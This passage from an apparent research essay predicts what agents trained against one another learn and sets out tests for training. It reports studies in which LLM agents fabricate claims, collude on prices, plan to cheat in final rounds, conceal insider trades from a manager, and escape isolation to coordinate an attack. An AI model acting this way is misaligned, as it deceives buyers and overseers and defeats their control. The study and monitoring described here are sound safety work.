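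The runs would have to be long. In Gavrilets and Vose's model, nothing usually happened in the first 3,000 generations, so a researcher who stopped there might have concluded that competition has no effect. Starting with networks that can already learn a little would save time, but the experiment would no longer test how the process begins.

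## What to expect of agent populations trained against each other

Developers who train agents against one another need to know what those agents will learn, whether or not social competition made primates intelligent. The evidence supports six predictions, which depend on whom the agents meet, who judges them and what they share. Much of this evidence comes from language models whose weights stayed fixed while they competed, so it shows behaviour that training could strengthen, but not by how much.

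*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to work together (miscoordination), agents with different goals may fail to cooperate (conflict), and agents that ought to compete may cooperate at someone else's expense (collusion). The Machiavellian hypothesis mostly concerns conflict.

They also list seven factors that can lead to these failures. One is selection pressure, which comes from training and from developers and customers choosing which systems to keep. Hammond and colleagues suspect that selecting agents by how well they do relative to others could favour dishonesty and spite, since one agent's loss is then another's gain. The starting model matters too. In an experiment they describe, language models played a repeated social dilemma, and later generations could inherit successful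 strategies. Populations of Claude cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout, while Gemini populations often cooperated less than 60 per cent. The six predictions are therefore tendencies, and their strength will probably vary between models.

### Narrow and varied pools of opponents

An agent that trains against one opponent, or against near-copies of it, will probably learn tactics that fail against unfamiliar opponents. Training rewards whatever beats the opponents present, so the agent can learn to exploit their quirks as readily as general weaknesses. This prediction has the best support of the six. Lanctot and colleagues' laser-tag agents did much worse with unfamiliar partners, the hidden players in He and colleagues' games gained nothing against a second language model, and the attacker that beat KataGo lost to amateurs.

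An agent trained against a single opponent should be worse at deceiving other opponents, unless its trick exploits a weakness most opponents share. Researchers could test this prediction by training copies of an agent, each against a different opponent, and then swapping the opponents. The prediction would be wrong if, in several different games, the copies deceived one another's opponents about as often as their own.

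A varied pool should instead produce agents that adapt to the individual opponent, as long as no fixed policy does well against the whole pool. For example, suppose agents play rock-paper-scissors, scoring 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, against opponents that each always play the same move. If a third of the opponents play each move, every fixed policy averages 0, but an agent that watches the first round can win all the rest. If 80 per cent always play paper and 10 per cent play each of the other moves, always playing scissors already earns an average of 0.7 per round, so adapting can add at most 0.3.

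The support here is moderate. Weis and colleagues trained agents that learned to identify different opponents within an episode, but only in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) warns that an agent trained to do well against a whole population tends to learn one general-purpose policy instead of adapting to each partner.

*CooT* (2025) shows how to measure adaptation, although its agent played a cooperative cooking game. The agent improved over the first 15 episodes with new partners and took five or six episodes to recover after one kind of partner change. In a game that rewards adaptation, the prediction would fail if agents from a varied pool did no better against a stranger in later rounds than in the first. It would also fail if they did equally well after researchers erased the record of earlier rounds.

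### Judges who see only claims, and judges who check

When a judge sees only what agents claim, the agents should misrepresent more, because an invented advantage makes them more attractive and carries no penalty. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had language models write product listings. Each model received some of a product's true features and its rivals' listings. Although their instructions required honesty, 63 to 80 per cent of the features the models added under competitive pressure had no support in the product's full record.

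Fabrication was negligible when a seller's product differed from its rivals' and rose sharply when many sellers offered the same thing, which suggests that competition contributed to it. Four language models acting as buyers chose listings with invented features more often than those without. The model that chose them least often still did so 80 per cent of the time when there was only one invented feature.

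The weights of these sellers, like those of the bidding agents, stayed fixed. In the audience experiment, training did update the agents' weights, but misleading messages usually became only slightly more common. The evidence is therefore strong that agents have an incentive to misrepresent, but weaker that training against such a judge makes them much more misleading. The prediction would fail if a copy trained on randomly chosen messages became just as misleading as one trained on the messages the judge preferred.

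If the judge checks claims, agents should make fewer false statements and rely more on evasion and on accusations that nobody can disprove, because a check penalises only some ways of misleading people. The models in He et al. changed in this direction during training, but no comparison isolated the cause, so the support is weak.

The mere possibility of a check doesn't seem to be enough. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 2,583 emails between language models that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Nobody instructed the models to deceive or collude. The researchers classed 12.6 per cent of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts to collude. About 65 per cent of these were classed as false claims.

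Agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked in their own bank records. In 73 per cent of cases, the sender had read those records within the previous simulated day. Some of the falsehoods may have been mistakes, but agents evidently kept making claims that someone could disprove. The shift to evasion should therefore appear only when someone checks the claims and agents lose something by making false ones. This prediction would be wrong if falsehoods then became rarer without evasive answers becoming more common.

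### Agents with a reputation to lose

Agents that keep their identities and reputations should mostly cooperate, but cheat when it is safe. A good record brings future trade, so an agent has less to lose from cheating as a long relationship nears its end.

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which GPT-4o played both sellers and buyers. Sellers knew the quality of their goods, while buyers discovered it after paying and then rated the seller. Before the sellers acted, the researchers asked them about their plans. Every seller showed an intention to exploit the final rounds, when bad ratings would no longer matter. Sixty-three per cent showed an intention to return under a new identity, and 43 per cent to exploit the first rounds, before any ratings appeared. Lei and colleagues cite a similar finding about people, that negative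 feedback on eBay sellers rose by 44 per cent before the sellers left the site.

Among the vending-machine businesses, by contrast, the odds that an email was misaligned fell by about 10 per cent with every 30 simulated days, although the simulated year had a fixed end. But the businesses did treat one another according to past behaviour. The odds that one business sent another a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if at least one of the last five emails it had received from that business was misaligned.

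The evidence for the prediction is therefore mixed, and stronger for agents' plans than for their actions. A direct test would train some agents in markets with a known last round and others in markets that could end at any time. The prediction would be wrong if cheating did not increase towards the known end and agents cheated just as often whether or not others could identify them.

### When agents have no reason to be rivals

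Agents that share a reward should collude instead of competing. Suppose two sellers can each set a high or a low price. Each earns 5 if both prices are high and 2 if both are low. If only one seller sets a low price, that seller earns 8 and the other earns nothing. With separate rewards, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so the low price is always the best response.

If training rewards each seller with the total, two high prices give 10, one high and one low give 8, and two low prices give 4. The high price is then each seller's best response whatever the other does, and customers pay more. These sellers have nothing to gain by cheating each other, so they can collude without any social cleverness. Alliances in the Machiavellian picture are between individuals with separate interests, who may have to detect or outwit a cheat.

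Shared weights are a less certain cause of collusion. An agent can predict a copy of itself more easily than it can predict a different agent. Hammond and colleagues also describe an argument that an agent playing a single prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy should cooperate, because the copy will probably make the same choice. But the hiders and seekers in Baker and colleagues' experiment shared a network and still competed, because their rewards were opposed. Shared weights probably make collusion easier without giving agents a reason to collude.

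The evidence from the vending-machine emails is inconclusive. The odds of misalignment were 1.12 times as high when sender and recipient came from the same provider as when they came from different providers, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 1.68. But when a different language model classified the emails, the ratio was 1.71 and the interval excluded 1. Sharing a provider is also only a rough proxy for sharing weights.

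Competitors with separate rewards can collude too. Attempts to collude, such as a proposal to sell standard snacks at $2.50, made up about 21 per cent of the misaligned emails. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. Profit margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors, an increase the study attributes to the algorithms learning to keep prices high.

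In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how teamwork affects behaviour under pressure. Their agents managed a firm's investments and received a public recommendation to hold a share, along with secret information about a coming merger. In some runs, one agent did everything. In others, one agent gathered information, a second recommended a strategy, and a third made the decision and reported it to a manager.

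Agents traded on the secret information, which counted as misaligned action, in 35.4 per cent of runs with single agents and 68.2 per cent of runs with teams. They also concealed the reason for the trade and maintained the deception when questioned in 31.0 per cent of single-agent runs and 62.2 per cent of team runs.

Once they had traded, teams were only slightly more deceptive than single agents. They concealed the reason for the trade in 91.4 per cent of cases, compared with 90.8 per cent for single agents, and 99.8 per cent of the teams that concealed it kept doing so, compared with 96.5 per cent of single agents. Persistent deception was more common among teams almost entirely because they traded more often. It would still have reached about 60 per cent if they had concealed their reasons at the single agents' rates.

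This result concerns coordination under pressure rather than competition. The three agents worked on the same task for the same firm, had no rivals, and had not been trained against other agents. Under what the researchers call existential pressure, the rate of misaligned action rose from 41.5 per cent with single agents to 95.6 per cent with teams. Even the effect of coordination is hard to isolate, because the deciding agent read a colleague's recommendation before acting. A single agent that read the same recommendation from a script might have traded just as often.

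Onyame and colleagues reduced persistent deception in teams considerably, to 30 per cent, by fine-tuning the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading. It fell to 15 per cent after a further stage, in which a small model trained for honesty guided the answers of mostly larger models.

Agents can also coordinate outside a staged scenario. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate and jointly attacked the company Hugging Face.

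The theoretical case for collusion under shared rewards is strong, but these studies did not vary the rewards during training. Researchers could do so by training sellers in four kinds of market, combining shared or separate rewards with shared or separate weights. If sellers with shared rewards undercut one another as often as sellers with separate rewards, the main prediction would be wrong. If shared weights made no difference under either kind of reward, only the prediction about weights would be wrong.

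### Can competition reward honesty?

Some economists would expect honesty to earn more than dishonesty once customers learn whom to trust, contrary to the gloomier predictions, because rivals can take a dishonest seller's customers.

Lei and colleagues provide good evidence that it can. In their market, a seller earned $4 on an honest high-quality product and $6 on a low-quality one sold as high-quality. They then let sellers back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and would receive the deposit if the claim was false. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability *p*, a seller who makes one expects to earn 6 − 8*p* dollars, which is less than the honest $4 whenever *p* is above one quarter.

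With deposits available, sales of misrepresented goods fell from an average of 45.8 to 14.0 per run. Sellers' profits rose from 1,234 to 1,625, and buyers' gains nearly doubled. These averages come from only five runs of each market. Sellers could describe goods only as high or low quality, so the experiment could not show whether they would replace false claims with evasion. Deposits made little difference in another test, in which sellers received messages about a price war. Misrepresented sales there averaged 8.0 with deposits and 9.8 without.

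Yang and colleagues offer the best evidence on reputation alone. The platform in their market never learns which claims are true and sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. It lowers a seller's reputation by

*c*(1 + λ*r*) max(0, *D* − τ).

Here *r* is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, *D* is the complaint rate, τ is the complaint rate the platform forgives, and *c* and λ set the severity. Forgiving some complaints protects honest sellers from mistaken ones. The penalty grows with reputation because buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so each lie draws fewer complaints. With λ = 3.6, τ = 0.075 and a complaint rate of 0.175, the penalty is 0.46*c* for a seller with the top reputation and 0.1*c* for one with no reputation.

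Losing reputation and sales barely changed what the models wrote. Fabrication fell only when the researchers also followed a drop in reputation with a note reminding the seller to watch its reputation and sales and reconsider whatever might have reduced them. When the note stayed in memory, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. A neutral note at the same moments had almost no effect.

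Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty. However, they report that when the note appeared every round, sellers became honest even where they lost nothing by lying. The note's wording may therefore have prompted honesty without any calculation about sales. Reinforcement learning could give a different result, because rewarding sales would strengthen honest listings if they sold better, even without a note.

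*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets for expert services and found that reputation had ambiguous effects on honesty. Buyers entered the market when prices were low enough and did not push experts towards honesty, even over repeated interactions.

Competition can reward honesty if buyers discover the truth in time and cheating costs a seller more than it earns. Adding rivals does not create either condition, and in Yang and colleagues' market, more direct competition led to more fabrication.

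### What to measure during training

A rising win rate or profit is compatible with any of the six outcomes. To tell the outcomes apart, a developer could save copies of the agents at regular intervals, freeze their weights and run the same tests on each set of copies.

| Test | Informative result | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bring in opponents from outside the pool | Deception stops working | Narrow tricks |
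| Change the opponent during a match | Performance drops, then recovers | Adaptation to individuals |
| Compare claims with the facts | False claims increase from one copy to the next | Misrepresentation |
| Let the judge check and penalise claims | False claims fall, but evasive answers increase | Evasion |
| Announce the last round or offer new identities | Cheating increases | Selective cheating |
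| Replace one seller with an independently trained one | High prices collapse | Collusion |

Li and colleagues show how to count false claims on a large scale. One language model lists the factual claims in each message, and ordinary code compares them with the simulator's records. When the researchers repeated the analysis with models from two other providers, they classed 11.5 and 10.4 per cent of emails as misaligned, close to the original 12.6. Evasion is harder to count because vagueness can't be checked against the records, so people should review a sample of the judgements about evasion.

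Evaluators who only read agents' reasoning would miss many cases of misalignment, as would those who only used other checks. Li and colleagues had summaries of the reasoning behind 218 misaligned emails, and only 33 of these summaries confirmed a misaligned intention. Summaries also showed knowing misrepresentation in 69 emails that had passed the other checks.

An outside evaluator would need the saved copies of the agents, their messages, the reward rules and a record of which agents share weights. Hammond and colleagues note that developers mostly test AI systems in isolation, and suggest adding tests in which an agent appears to be unmonitored and could benefit by acting against others. Testing only one finished agent could miss collusion, because the agent may behave well until it meets a copy of itself.
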